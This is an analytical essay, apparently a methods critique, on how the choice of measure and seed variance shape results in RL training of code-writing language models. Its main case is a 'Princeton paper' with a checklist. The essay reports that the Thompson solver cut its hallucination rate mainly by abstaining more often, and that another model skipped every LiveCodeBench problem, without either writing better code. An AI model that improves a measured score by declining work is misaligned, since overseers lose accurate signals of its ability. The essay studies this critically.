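Different measures can produce different winners from the same runs. Verma compared four ways of stabilizing the training of a large model. One method had the best validation accuracy after 40 steps but ranked fourth on the highest training reward within 100 steps. A researcher who chooses between such measures after seeing the results can make almost any method look good without reporting a false number.

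An advantage seen on one training seed may not hold on others. *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) compares a modified GRPO with the ordinary version on AIME problems. On the seed used for the paper's main experiment, the modified version had the higher chance of solving a problem in one attempt, 8.6% against 7.6%, but it was slightly behind on the other two seeds. Its chance of solving a problem at least once in 256 attempts was higher on all three seeds, by 2.3 to 4.4 percentage points.

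The Princeton results on LiveCodeBench depend just as much on the measure. The Thompson solver had a hallucination rate of 0.5675, compared with 0.8400 for fixed-binary and 0.8525 for the untrained model, but its estimated principal's value was lower than either of theirs or solver-only's. Agarwal and colleagues explain that the Thompson solver abstained much more often, and that the balance it had learned between answering and abstaining didn't suit the new problems.

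The solver-only model trained with a reward for abstaining had no hallucinations at all, because it skipped all 400 LiveCodeBench problems.

The Thompson solver abstained more selectively. When Agarwal and colleagues blocked abstention on LiveCodeBench, 99% of its answers failed on the problems it would have skipped, compared with 85% on all problems. On the validation problems, the figures were 86% and 58%.

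These numbers roughly suggest that the hallucination rate fell mostly because the solver answered less often, and partly because it abstained more often on problems where it would otherwise have hallucinated. This assumes that blocking abstention doesn't affect the other answers. On that assumption, the solver abstained on about 29% of the LiveCodeBench problems. Abstaining on that many at random would have lowered its hallucination rate from 0.85 to about 0.61, and the actual rate was 0.57. On the validation problems, it abstained about 34% of the time. Random abstention would have lowered the rate from 0.58 to about 0.38, and the actual rate was 0.286.

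The solver shows little sign of having also learned to write better programs. When it was forced to answer, its failure rate was about the same as the untrained model's hallucination rate on LiveCodeBench, and only slightly lower on the validation problems (58% against 61.9%). This comparison is rough, because the untrained model may also have abstained or run out of space on some problems. Forcing the solvers from all methods to answer would make the comparison fair.

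By the same estimate, the solver would have solved only about one of the roughly 114 LiveCodeBench problems it skipped, so lost solutions can't explain much of the principal's low value. Abstaining could still lower the value if an error that the auditor catches scores higher than an abstention, because a solver with a good auditor would then do better by guessing. A weaker auditor could also be responsible.

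Fixed-binary also did better in another test, where the solvers could revise their programs after reading the auditor's feedback. With fixed-binary, the solvers corrected 15 wrong programs and broke 4 correct ones, compared with 10 corrected and 13 broken with Thompson.

The natural primary measure for a reward search is the principal's value, because the controller optimizes it. If the designer cares more about hallucinations, the plan should also set a minimum share of problems that the solver must answer, or compare all solvers at the same abstention rate. Secondary measures are still useful if the researcher reports each one for every method.

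### A checklist, applied to the Princeton paper

| What to look for | The Princeton paper |
|---|---|
| A claim about a clearly defined target | Credits adaptive selection, but the runs can't separate it from switching or from different rewards |
| A primary measure fixed in advance | Reports several measures, including unfavourable ones, but doesn't describe choosing one beforehand |
| A complete log of the search | Publishes pull counts and final estimates, but not the sequence of profiles, the measurements or the selection probabilities |
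| An evaluation separate from the search | Uses a separate evaluator with eight answers to each of 200 problems, and also tests on LiveCodeBench |
| Comparisons that isolate the claimed cause | Has three static baselines, but no winner held fixed, average profile, random rotation or replay |
| Equal compute, including tuning | Matches optimizer steps and acknowledges the extra cost of running an auditor, but gives the baselines no tuning budget |
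| Several new training runs per method | Has one run per method, and says so |
| An account of every run | Mentions failed jobs, relaunches and additional seeds, but doesn't report all their results |
| Stated limits | Acknowledges the small number of runs, the simple task and the failure of the principal's value to carry over |

The paper's evaluation is good, and it is open about its limits. The published reward tables and final log let outsiders calculate the average profile and see how little the controller favoured any one profile. The test with blocked abstention is also a good check on the paper's headline number.

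The unreported runs matter more than they would in a paper with many seeds. *Alignment as Equilibrium Design*, the May forum post, reported a 32% reduction in hallucinations, and by November the figure was 52%. Without the unreported runs, readers can't tell how much of that change comes from the seed.

A modest follow-up of three new runs each of the controller, random rotation and the average profile could fill the largest gaps in the evidence. It would take about 540 processor-hours. If the between-run spread is 0.05, each comparison would have about an 80% chance of detecting a 0.15 difference in the hallucination rate, roughly half the reported difference. The researchers would need to report the principal's value and abstention rate alongside the hallucination rate, because there is a risk of abstention collapse under the average profile.
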